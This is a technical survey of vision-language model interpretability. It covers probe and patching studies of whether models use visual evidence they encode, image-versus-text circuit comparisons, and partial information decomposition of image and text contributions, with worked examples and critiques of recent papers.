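| Direction | Probe accuracy | Model with the picture | Model with a blank image |
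|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 84.9% | 82.4% | 49.4% |
| Above or below | 94.1% | 58.5% | 59.6% |
| In front or behind | 77.2% | 31.4% | 45.1% |

The probe did best on "above or below" questions, where the model didn't use the picture at all. Steering raised the model's accuracy on these questions by 21 points with the picture and by 19 points with a blank image, so the gain is weak evidence that steering recovered visual knowledge. On "in front or behind" questions, the model did worse with the picture than without it, so it was using visual information the wrong way round. The researchers found the same three patterns across fourteen models.

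They attribute the probe's 94 per cent to the model's tendency to answer "above", but giving the same answer every time would score at most 69 per cent, because "below" was the right answer to 69 per cent of the questions. The questions probably contain clues, such as the names of the objects. With a blank image, the model still scored 70 per cent when both answers were weighted equally, whereas giving the same answer every time would score 50. Running the probe on blank images would show how much of its accuracy comes from the words.

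An intervention that has no effect can also mislead. *Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang, 2026) studies yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. When the three models it tested answered wrongly, the logit lens recovered the right answer from their middle layers 68 to 91 per cent of the time. Patching those layers with activations from another example almost never corrected the answer, and Zhang concludes that the readable answer isn't causally active.

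Both findings are open to doubt. The lens returned "yes" for at least 95 per cent of the errors where "yes" was right, but "no" for fewer than 5 per cent of those where "no" was right. A lens that returned "yes" for every picture would give nearly the same result. The patches came from examples with the opposite right answer, so when the model had wrongly said "no", the patch contained evidence for "no". There was little reason to expect such a patch to correct the error, even if the middle layers had a strong effect.

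Other experiments found clearer effects. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) froze the visual tokens of the object a question was about, so that later layers couldn't update them. The model became less confident about that object's colour, which suggests that it uses those updates. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) patched Qwen3-VL-4B, InternVL3.5-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, and found two routes for visual information. The importance of each route varied with the task. The layers where a probe works can also differ from those where an intervention works. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that a probe on the full vector in Chameleon-7B succeeded at every layer, while interventions had their largest effect at layer 5.

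### Wrong answers despite encoded evidence

If a model calls a red traffic light green, either its vectors lack the colour or it fails to use the colour they contain. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how often each happens. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in 6,074 photographs, and listed the possible answers in each question.

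Their readout, VELens, applies the logit lens to the visual tokens inside the object's annotated region. At each layer, it ranks the model's vocabulary and computes the share of competing words that rank below the correct one. For example, if "red" ranks above eight of the ten other colours, the score is 0.8. VELens averages the scores over the region, and a logistic regression uses the averages from all layers to predict whether the attribute is encoded. The researchers trained the regression on attributes that human annotators had marked as present or absent.

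A second readout checks whether the model represents the object. The rank-based version ranks the object's name against the rest of the vocabulary, and the classifier learns to distinguish tokens inside the region from those outside it. The evidence counts as encoded only if both readouts are positive. Visual tokens come before the question and can't be influenced by it, so the attribute score can't come from clues in the question's wording.

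The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Combining the rank-based attribute score with an object readout that measures attention from the object's name to its region gave an AUC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen. Using rank-based scores for both the attribute and the object gave 0.94 and 0.90. Ordinary linear probes did almost as well on colour and material, but they need training examples for every value, whereas one version of VELens also works for colours it wasn't trained on.

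Among the wrong answers, VELens found the needed evidence in 84.4 per cent of cases for LLaVA and 70.0 per cent for Qwen. Because the probe makes mistakes, Veikherman and colleagues also derived a lower bound. Let μ be the true share of errors with encoded evidence, and *n* the share in which the probe finds none. The probe can find none because it missed the evidence or because the evidence wasn't there:

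$$n=P(\text{none}\mid\text{encoded})\,\mu+P(\text{none}\mid\text{missing})\,(1-\mu)\;\ge\;P(\text{none}\mid\text{missing})\,(1-\mu)$$

Nobody can observe the last probability directly, so the researchers add noise to the object in each picture and measure how often the probe finds no evidence then. Call this rate $n_{\text{noise}}$. They assume that the probe comes up empty at least as often when the evidence is truly missing, which gives

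$$\mu\ \ge\ 1-\frac{n}{n_{\text{noise}}}$$

For LLaVA, *n* is 100 − 84.4 = 15.6 per cent. The published bound implies that $n_{\text{noise}}$ is about 69 per cent, so

$$\mu\ \ge\ 1-\frac{0.156}{0.693}\approx 0.775$$

At least 77.5 per cent of LLaVA's errors and at least 61.0 per cent of Qwen's would then be failures to use encoded evidence.

The bound depends on this assumption, which may be wrong. A model might represent a fire engine without its colour, yet "red" could still rank high because fire engines are usually red. Noise on the object weakens this cue too, so tests on the noisy pictures may underestimate how often correlated cues cause false detections. If the probe detected nothing in only 40 per cent of the errors where evidence was missing, the guaranteed share for LLaVA would fall to 1 − 0.156/0.40, or 61 per cent. However, the assumption may be cautious. The researchers chose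 a noise level at which people can still see the right answer, so some of the probe's detections in the noisy pictures are probably correct.

Some of the errors may also come from the labels. The researchers merged the dataset's detailed labels into broader ones, so that "beige" became "white" and "octagonal" became "triangular". A model that calls a beige wall brown would count as wrong, though its answer is defensible. VELens also gives separate verdicts for "red" and "green", which can both be positive, so it would help to know how often it finds evidence for the model's wrong answer in the same picture.

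To test whether models could make better use of the evidence, the researchers increased the attention from every text token to the object's region at every layer, multiplying each weight by about 7.4 before renormalisation. This corrected 25.2 per cent of the errors with detected evidence and 12 per cent of the other errors, but made 4.7 per cent of the correct answers wrong. The difference between the two groups of errors suggests that VELens detects something the model can use, although the groups may also differ in other ways, such as the size of the object. Three quarters of the errors with detected evidence remained, so too little attention to the object explains at most part of the problem.

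The study covers three kinds of attribute and two models with about 7 billion parameters. Both the readout and the intervention require a known object region. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) does not require one, because it highlights the regions that the model's deeper layers attend to. This raised accuracy in models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families.

### Image encoders that outperform the full model

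Researchers can compare a vision-language model with its own image encoder on tasks that require little knowledge beyond the picture. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen et al., 2025) tested existing models that each join one of four encoders to the language model Vicuña. In the matching tasks, the model had to say which of four marked points in one picture corresponds to a reference point in another. To test the encoder alone, the researchers chose the point whose patch had the highest cosine similarity to the patch at the reference point. The encoder was identical in both tests because the models' developers had trained only the connector. The table shows accuracies for the encoder DINOv2 and the full model built on it.

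| Task | Encoder alone | Full model | Full model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching parts of similar objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Matching points in the same scene | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Which object is closer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Matching parts by function | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Matching art styles | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Finding the different 3D object | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

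The full model often did no better with the picture than without it. DINOv2 was the best encoder on five of the six tasks, but the model built on it wasn't the best full model on any of them. Testing the full model can therefore give the wrong impression of which encoder represents a scene best.

The comparison favours the encoder because the researchers have already turned the question into a calculation. They know where the marked points are and that the task is to compare them, while the full model has to find the points, read their labels and understand the question. The depth task also uses a readout trained on other images with known depths.

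To narrow down the cause, Fu and colleagues tried the same readouts on the vectors inside the language model. These mostly still worked, so the connector and the language model's layers had not destroyed the information. Tuning the prompt on 1,000 examples barely helped. They then fine-tuned the encoder, the connector and the language model separately on 5,000 examples, with the same number of adjustable parameters each time. On most tasks, fine-tuning the language model helped the most, and on the matching tasks it also increased attention to the marked points. These results suggest that the language model is the main bottleneck, but they don't show whether it fails to find the relevant patches or fails to compare them.

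Whether a model uses the visual information it holds may depend partly on whether it has a name for what it sees. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that models match nameable things much better than unnameable ones, even when probes can read out enough information about both. Teaching a model arbitrary names for unfamiliar shapes closed much of the gap. With names, a model can compare two words instead of two sets of visual details, which would also explain why word-like visual tokens don't guarantee good perception.

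But language models don't always use visual information poorly. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) restricted how visual representations in three CLIP-based models could draw on their context. The language models largely made up for the loss.

### The same task in pictures and in text

A pictured banana and the word "banana" could have similar vectors that different attention heads process, or different vectors that the same heads process. A shared concept direction is therefore not evidence that the model processes images and text with the same components, or vice versa.

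Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, studied the computation directly in Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. They wrote five tasks in matching image and text versions: counting, arithmetic, the order of objects in a scene, facts about people and landmarks, and the mood of a scene. For counting, the model saw either a picture of several objects or a list of their names, followed by a question such as how many bananas there were.

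For each version of a task, the researchers looked for a circuit, a small set of attention heads and neurons that is enough to perform it. They estimated every component's effect with a fast approximation to patching and kept the most important ones. To test the result, they replaced the activations of all other components with those from a prompt that has a different answer. The circuit's faithfulness is

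$$F=\frac{LD_{\text{circuit}}-LD_{\text{none}}}{LD_{\text{full}}-LD_{\text{none}}}$$

where *LD* is the score of the right answer minus that of the other answer, $LD_{\text{full}}$ is its value in the intact model, and $LD_{\text{none}}$ its value when every component has been replaced. They used the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 80 per cent.

On average, the image and text circuits for a task overlapped by only 18 per cent, on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 100 means identical circuits. The overlap was close to zero at the positions holding the picture or the list, 12 per cent at the positions holding the question, and 38 per cent at the last position, where the model produces its answer.

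The researchers then swapped parts of the circuits. For example, they kept the image circuit but replaced the components that process the question with those from the text circuit. Faithfulness stayed high when they swapped the components that process the question or those that produce the answer, but fell to the level of random components when they swapped those that process the picture or the list. The largest functional difference between images and text is therefore in how the model processes the data.

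The swaps also weaken the claim that images and text use separate circuits. If the text circuit's question components also work for pictures, they may well be active for pictures too, even though the selection procedure left them out. When several sets of components would work, small differences in the scores determine which one is selected. Comparing two circuits found from different prompts for the same task and modality would give a baseline for overlap. Without that baseline, the 18 per cent figure is hard to interpret, but the failed swaps at the data positions are good evidence of a real difference.

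Nikankin and colleagues also found that visual tokens became more similar to the matching text tokens in later layers, perhaps too late for the rest of the model to benefit. They copied the visual tokens' vectors from later layers back into earlier ones and ran the model again. Accuracy on the image tasks rose by 4.6 points on average, which closed about a third of the gap to the text versions. The same procedure usually helped less on text, so extra processing alone doesn't explain the gain. But they chose the best pair of layers from many combinations. The gain was also uneven. Pixtral improved by 17.8 points on mood, while Qwen2-VL improved by 0.3 points on facts.

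Recalling facts about a picture may be harder because it takes two steps. *Too Late to Recall*, by Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, argues that a model must first identify what the picture shows and then recall the fact about it. If the first step finishes late, few layers remain for the second. The model could then give a pictured landmark nearly the same vector as its written name and still fail to recall which country the landmark is in.

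## Dividing an answer's information between image and text

Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, measures in bits how much of the information behind an answer comes from the image and how much from the text. It splits this information into redundant, image-unique, text-unique and synergistic parts. Changing a model's internal vectors can show that an answer depends on them, but not how much each input contributes.

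A bit is the uncertainty in a fair yes-or-no question. If an answer *Y* takes each value *y* with probability *p*(*y*), its uncertainty, or entropy, is $H(Y)=-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$. This is 1 bit for two equally likely answers and 2 bits for four. The mutual information *I*(*X*; *Y*) is the average amount by which knowing *X* reduces that uncertainty. For an image *V* and a text *T*, the four parts must satisfy

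$$\begin{aligned}I(V;Y)&=R+U_V\\ I(T;Y)&=R+U_T\\ I(V,T;Y)&=R+U_V+U_T+S\end{aligned}$$

where *R* is redundant, $U_V$ image-unique, $U_T$ text-unique and *S* synergistic information.

Suppose a banana is equally likely to be yellow or green, the picture shows its colour, and the text names it. Either input alone gives 1 bit about the colour, and the two together still give only 1 bit. The image's information, *R* + $U_V$, therefore equals the total, so $U_T$ and *S* must be zero. The text's information, *R* + $U_T$, also equals the total, so $U_V$ is zero too and the whole bit is redundant.

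Now suppose a picture shows a lamp that is equally likely to be on or off, and a text independently states that it is on or off, also with equal chances. The question is whether the picture and text disagree, so the answer is the exclusive-or of two independent bits. Someone who has only the picture or only the text has a 50 per cent chance of being right. Each input alone gives 0 bits about the answer, but together they give 1 bit, all of which is synergistic.

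### Three measurements and four unknowns

In both examples, the rule that no part can be negative was enough to determine the split. Usually it isn't, because there are four unknown parts and only three measurable quantities. For any redundancy *r*, the other parts follow:

$$U_V=I(V;Y)-r,\qquad U_T=I(T;Y)-r,\qquad S=I(V,T;Y)-I(V;Y)-I(T;Y)+r$$

Suppose a picture shows whether some balls are red or blue, and a text states whether there are one or two. The answer gives both facts, such as "two red", and all four combinations are equally likely. Each input alone gives 1 bit about the answer, and together they give 2. Any *r* between 0 and 1 fits these measurements.

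Williams and Beer's original measure calculates how much each input reveals about each possible answer, takes the smaller amount and averages it over the answers. Here one input reveals the colour and the other the number, but both always reveal 1 bit, so the measure finds 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. A definition that Bertschinger and colleagues proposed in 2014 gives no redundancy, no synergy and 1 bit unique to each input. More data would make estimates of the three quantities more precise but wouldn't determine *r*, just as more image–text pairs can't determine which axes are concepts.

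### Two older ways to assign credit

Hessel and Lee (2020) avoided the problem by asking what a model loses without interactions between its inputs. They ran the model on every combination of *N* images and *N* texts and replaced its score *f* with the closest score that simply adds an image term and a text term:

$$\hat f(v_i,t_j)=\frac1N\sum_k f(v_i,t_k)+\frac1N\sum_k f(v_k,t_j)-\frac1{N^2}\sum_{k,l}f(v_k,t_l)$$

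If a model scores the lamp example as 1 for "disagree" and 0 for "agree", every average is 0.5. The additive version therefore gives every combination 0.5, and accuracy falls from 100 to 50 per cent. On seven tasks that involve classifying images with accompanying text, Hessel and Lee found that removing the interactions often reduced accuracy only slightly or not at all, even in models that could learn them.

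However, the accuracy lost does not measure synergy. Suppose a post is an advertisement only if the picture shows a product and the text names a price, and each happens independently half the time. A score that adds 1 for a product and 1 for a price identifies every advertisement with a threshold of 1.5, so the additive version loses no accuracy. But each input alone gives 0.31 bits and the two together give 0.81, so at least 0.19 bits are synergistic.

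MM-SHAP, which Parcalabescu and Frank introduced in 2023, instead shares the credit between the inputs using Shapley values from game theory. An input's Shapley value is the average gain from adding it, over every order in which one could add the inputs. If the gain is mutual information and there are two inputs, the image's share is

$$\tfrac12 I(V;Y)+\tfrac12\big[I(V,T;Y)-I(T;Y)\big]=U_V+\frac{R+S}{2}$$

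This share doesn't depend on *r*, so Shapley values need no extra definition. But they assign half a bit each to the image and the text for both the banana and the lamp, although the information is fully redundant in one case and fully synergistic in the other.

MM-SHAP uses the model's score and treats each image patch and piece of text as a separate input. It adds up the absolute Shapley values for each modality and reports the text's share of the total. Parcalabescu and Frank applied it to six models, including CLIP, and found that some relied more on images and others more on text, which contradicted the common assumption that such models neglect one particular modality. MultiSHAP (2025) extended the approach by assigning credit to interactions between image patches and words. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*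 (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) raises a related objection to tests that remove one modality, because a fall in accuracy doesn't show whether the lost information was unique or synergistic.

### The definition used for large models

Recent studies of whole models use the definition by Bertschinger and colleagues. It considers every joint distribution *Q* that keeps the image's relation to the answer and the text's relation to the answer, but may change which images and texts go together. Among these distributions, it finds the smallest joint information:

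$$M=\min_{Q}\, I_Q(V,T;Y)\quad\text{with}\quad Q(v,y)=P(v,y),\;\; Q(t,y)=P(t,y)$$

The four parts are then

$$S=I(V,T;Y)-M,\quad U_V=M-I(T;Y),\quad U_T=M-I(V;Y),\quad R=I(V;Y)+I(T;Y)-M$$

In the lamp example, neither the picture nor the text alone is related to the answer. A distribution in which the picture, text and answer are all independent therefore satisfies both constraints, which gives *M* = 0 and *S* = 1. For the coloured balls, the answer determines both the picture and the text, so *Q* must equal the real distribution. Then *M* = 2, and each input has 1 unique bit.

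Searching all such distributions is infeasible for vectors with thousands of coordinates, so researchers use BATCH, an estimator that Paul Pu Liang and colleagues introduced in 2023. For each possible answer, two small networks score how well each image vector in a batch goes with each text vector. An algorithm then alternately rescales the rows and columns of these score tables until both constraints hold. Training repeats these steps and adjusts the networks to lower the joint information. If training stops with the joint information 0.1 bits above its true minimum, the estimates of synergy and redundancy are each 0.1 bits too low, and those of both unique parts are each 0.1 bits too high.

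### A profile of 26 models

In *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026) applied BATCH to 26 generative models with 0.5 to 90 billion parameters. They used multiple-choice questions because the estimator needs a fixed list of answers. Each model answered with both inputs, then with its text embeddings replaced by random noise of the same mean and spread, and then with its image embeddings replaced in the same way. *Y* is the model's own answer, right or wrong, so visual evidence that the model encodes but doesn't use adds nothing to any of the four parts.

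Redundant and image-unique information were small almost everywhere, so the comparison concerns synergy and text-unique information. The table shows rank correlations across the 26 models.

| Benchmark | Synergy and accuracy | Text-unique information and accuracy | Synergy and accuracy lost without the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench (general questions) | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| POPE (whether an object is present) | 0.74 | −0.01 | 0.74 |
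| Reefknot (relations between objects) | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| PMC-VQA (medical pictures) | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

On MMBench and POPE, synergy made up a large share of the information, and models with more synergy were more accurate. On Reefknot and PMC-VQA, text-unique information made up a larger share, and accuracy was typically 20 to 30 per cent lower. Model families also differed consistently. On MMBench, synergy was 1.11 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and only 0.17 for Gemma3-4B. On PMC-VQA, text-unique information was 0.67 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 1.86 for Gemma3-4B.

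Fang and colleagues found a similar pattern with 20 models and six benchmarks. On Reefknot, PMC-VQA and MMMU (a set of college-level questions), text-unique information made up more than 60 per cent of the total. Because they used the same estimator and the same kind of masking, their results support the pattern across models and benchmarks but don't test the method.

### When reading a picture counts as synergy

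Replacing the text with noise also removes the question and the answer options. A photograph of a street, for example, doesn't show that the question is about the colour of the pavement. If the model's image-only prediction gives the listed options too little total probability, Xiu and colleagues replace it with equal probabilities. In one of their worked examples, all four models' image-only predictions gave each of the four options 25 per cent.

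If the image alone gives no information, *R* and $U_V$ are zero under every definition, which leaves

$$U_T=I(T;Y),\qquad S=I(V,T;Y)-I(T;Y)$$

Synergy is then what the image adds to the question. Reading a single colour from a picture counts as synergy, just as a complex comparison of picture and text does. The correlation between synergy and the accuracy lost without the image is also less surprising, since both come from comparing the model with and without the picture. POPE is a partial exception because it also produced noticeable redundancy.

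Text-unique information often reflects what a model can guess without the image. In *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) give the example of a question about a pavement's colour whose wording and options strongly favour "gray". The image also contains the answer, but a model can answer correctly without using it.

A text-only guess can count as text-unique information even if the image later changes the answer, because the estimator measures how far the text-only prediction departs from the average prediction, not whether it agrees with the model's final answer. When Xiu and colleagues asked which state a map showed, Gemma3 strongly favoured "Vermont" from the text alone, then correctly chose Massachusetts once it had the picture. The analysis still gave this example high text-unique information and no synergy. Xiu and colleagues interpret this as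 the image correcting a language bias without fusion. A model with a "language-centric" profile may therefore make confident guesses from text that its visual input later overrules.

Fang and colleagues kept the question fixed when they studied models that take video, sound and text. They decomposed the information that video and sound add once the model has the question, *I*(*Y*; video, sound | text). On questions designed to require both video and sound, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B had 1.42 bits of video-unique information, 0.65 bits of sound-unique information and only 0.32 bits of synergy. With the question fixed, a fact visible in the video counts as video-unique. The small image-unique part in studies of pictures and text is therefore not evidence that images contribute little.

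### Using the profile to choose training examples

If the four parts describe something useful, they should help to choose training data. Fang and colleagues scored 3,000 MMBench questions for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They tripled the weight of questions where combining the inputs sharpened the prediction but measured synergy was low, and halved the weight of those the model answered mostly from the text. Fine-tuning on the weighted data raised accuracy on MMStar, a benchmark designed to require the image, to 64.3 per cent, compared with 62.0 per cent for unweighted fine-tuning.

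A simpler method, which chose questions by how much removing the image affected the model, reached 63.0 per cent, almost half of the gain. The weighting also slightly lowered accuracy on MMMU and PMC-VQA. With the weighting, Gemma3-12B's accuracy on MMStar fell from 56.2 to 54.3 per cent. The experiment shows that the scores can guide training for some models, but it doesn't establish that more synergy caused the improvement.

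Xiu and colleagues also measured how the profile changes during training. In LLaVA-1.5, all four parts stayed near zero while only the connector was learning. Synergy and text-unique information rose once the language model also learned to answer questions about images. They conclude that this later stage teaches the model to combine images and text. But the near-zero text-unique information in the earlier stage is odd, because the language model could already guess from text. A model that hasn't yet learned to answer with a single letter may give the listed options too little probability, in which case the method treats it as having no information.

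### The split changes from layer to layer

To find out where the model combines its inputs, Xiu and colleagues applied the logit lens to each layer's output. Text-unique information built up until the second-to-last layer and then dropped, while synergy rose sharply at the last one. In *How Vision Becomes Language*, Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026) found nearly the opposite in LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B, where text-unique information rose steeply from about layer 19 and made up roughly 82 per cent of the total at the end.

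The two studies mean different things by "text". Xiu and colleagues mean the model's textual input. Wu and colleagues use the average of the vectors at the question's positions in each layer, which may already contain information from the image. In the lamp example, the answer is fully synergistic at the input. But if the vectors at the question's positions encode by layer 20 whether the picture and text disagree, they alone give the whole bit, and it becomes text-unique. If the model successfully combines the two inputs in earlier layers, text-unique information should therefore rise in later ones.

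Wu and colleagues tested this explanation by preventing the question tokens in LLaVA-1.6-7B from attending to the image tokens at any layer. They predicted that image-unique information, synergy and the total would all increase. All three rose in two of six tasks, identifying relations between objects and logical selection. In the relations task, image-unique information rose from 0.72 to 0.85 bits, synergy from 0.85 to 1.07 bits and the total by 8.6 per cent.

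The text-unique part is harder to reconcile with their explanation. If most of it had come from the image by this route, blocking the route should have removed most of it. But it rose by 4 to 10 per cent in three tasks and fell by at most about 3 per cent in the others. Wu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated, but the question's positions had no direct access to the image in those layers either. The measured text-unique part may be mostly something other than visual information that has moved into the text.

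There are also reasons to doubt the numbers. The average total was 22 bits, but each task needed roughly 900 examples, and fewer than 10 bits are enough to tell that many apart. Wu and colleagues define redundancy as the smaller of *I*(*V*; *Y*) and *I*(*T*; *Y*), so one of the unique parts must be zero, yet both are positive in their table for five of the six tasks. Synergy is below 2 per cent in the abstract but 2.5 to 11 per cent in the same table. Wu and colleagues advise caution about the absolute values. The timing of the changes is more credible because it was very similar in both models, though both belong to the same family.

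### Directions instead of distributions

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOPID*, use the geometry of the matrices that hold a model's vectors instead of estimating distributions. Their method, GeoPID, finds the 64 main directions of the image vectors and the 64 main directions of the text vectors in a layer. Image directions that nearly coincide with text directions form the shared space. The image-unique space consists of the main directions of the image vectors after the text directions are removed, and the text-unique space consists of the main directions of the text vectors after the image directions are removed. The space for synergy is everything outside the 128 main directions of the two sets combined.

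GeoPID then projects the vector at the last input position, where the model is about to answer, onto each space. For *N* questions, of which $n_c$ have answer *c*, it measures the information about the answer from the cosine similarities $K_{ij}$ between the projected vectors:

$$I_2=\log\frac{N^2\sum_{y_i=y_j}K_{ij}^2}{\big(\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2\big)\big(\sum_c n_c^2\big)}$$

For example, two questions might have the answer "yes" and two the answer "no". If vectors for the same answer coincide and vectors for different answers are at right angles, the fraction is (16 × 8)/(8 × 8) = 2, so the information is 1 bit. But if the "no" vectors point exactly opposite to the "yes" vectors, all the squared cosines are 1, so the fraction is 1 and the information is 0, even though a linear classifier could separate the two answers perfectly. The measure can therefore miss an answer that the model encodes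 in a vector's sign.

Kim and colleagues calculate synergy by subtracting the information that remains when each question comes with the wrong picture. They analysed 22 models and used Claude Opus 5 to sort benchmark questions by the evidence needed to answer them. The table gives GeoPID's values as multiples of the total information, followed by the accuracy lost when a blank image replaces the picture.

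| Evidence needed | Redundant | Image-unique | Text-unique | Synergistic | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text is enough | 0.18 | 1.15 | 0.92 | 2.24 | 3.9 |
| Text suggests the answer | 0.17 | 1.17 | 1.03 | 3.27 | 19.3 |
| Looking at the picture | 0.22 | 1.34 | 0.90 | 3.56 | 35.4 |
| Text and picture together | 0.19 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 3.55 | 28.9 |

The four parts in each row should add up to 1, but their sums are between 4.5 and 6.0. GeoPID is therefore not a partial information decomposition in the strict sense. Its values are better understood as separate indicators that measure overlapping information.

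Some of these quantities are sensible indicators. Synergy is highest for the two kinds of question that require the image. Across 308 combinations of model and benchmark, it has a rank correlation of 0.73 with the accuracy lost when the image is removed, which agrees with the result Xiu and colleagues got using a very different method. But total information alone has a correlation of 0.70, so splitting it adds little to this prediction.

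### Amplifying the image-unique directions

Kim and colleagues also used GeoPID to change the models. At one layer, they multiplied each visual token's component in the image-unique space by 1 + α. They chose the layer and α for each model and benchmark using 100 questions with known answers. On the remaining questions, accuracy rose from 70.3 to 75.4 per cent. The gain was largest, at 9.6 points, for questions that needed both the text and the picture.

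Most of the improvement came from three closely related models. When Kim and colleagues chose the settings with a fixed rule based on each model's geometry, the three ViGoRL models gained 22 to 45 points, while the other 19 gained 0.8 points on average. Before the change, the models that relied most on text chose the same answer option 72 per cent of the time, although the most common correct option was right only 39 per cent of the time. Afterwards, this share fell to 54 per cent. Some of the gain may therefore come from weakening the models' preference for one letter.

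Replacing the picture distinguishes this effect from better use of the image. In the models that relied most on text, accuracy on questions that required looking at the picture rose by 13.1 points with the right picture and 1.0 with a picture from another question, and fell by 0.2 with a blank one. This is good evidence that the intervention helped these models use what the picture showed. On questions that the text alone could answer, accuracy rose by 22.6 points with the right picture and 17.7 with one from another question, so the content of the picture explains little of that gain.

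### From questions to captions

These studies don't directly measure how a dual encoder aligns images with captions. A question lacks information that a caption would supply, so it overlaps with the image much less than a caption does. The low redundancy in most of the question-answering results therefore doesn't imply that CLIP's images and captions share little information.

With captions, the split would depend on the answer chosen. If the answer is whether a caption belongs to an image, and matches and mismatches use the same images and captions equally often, neither input alone gives any information about the answer. All the information is then synergistic, as in the lamp example. If the answer is whether the scene contains a dog, and both the photograph and the caption show this, the information is redundant. A decomposition could measure how much of this shared content each embedding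 carries, but the number of bits could be the same whether the embeddings share one "dog" direction or have two linked directions.
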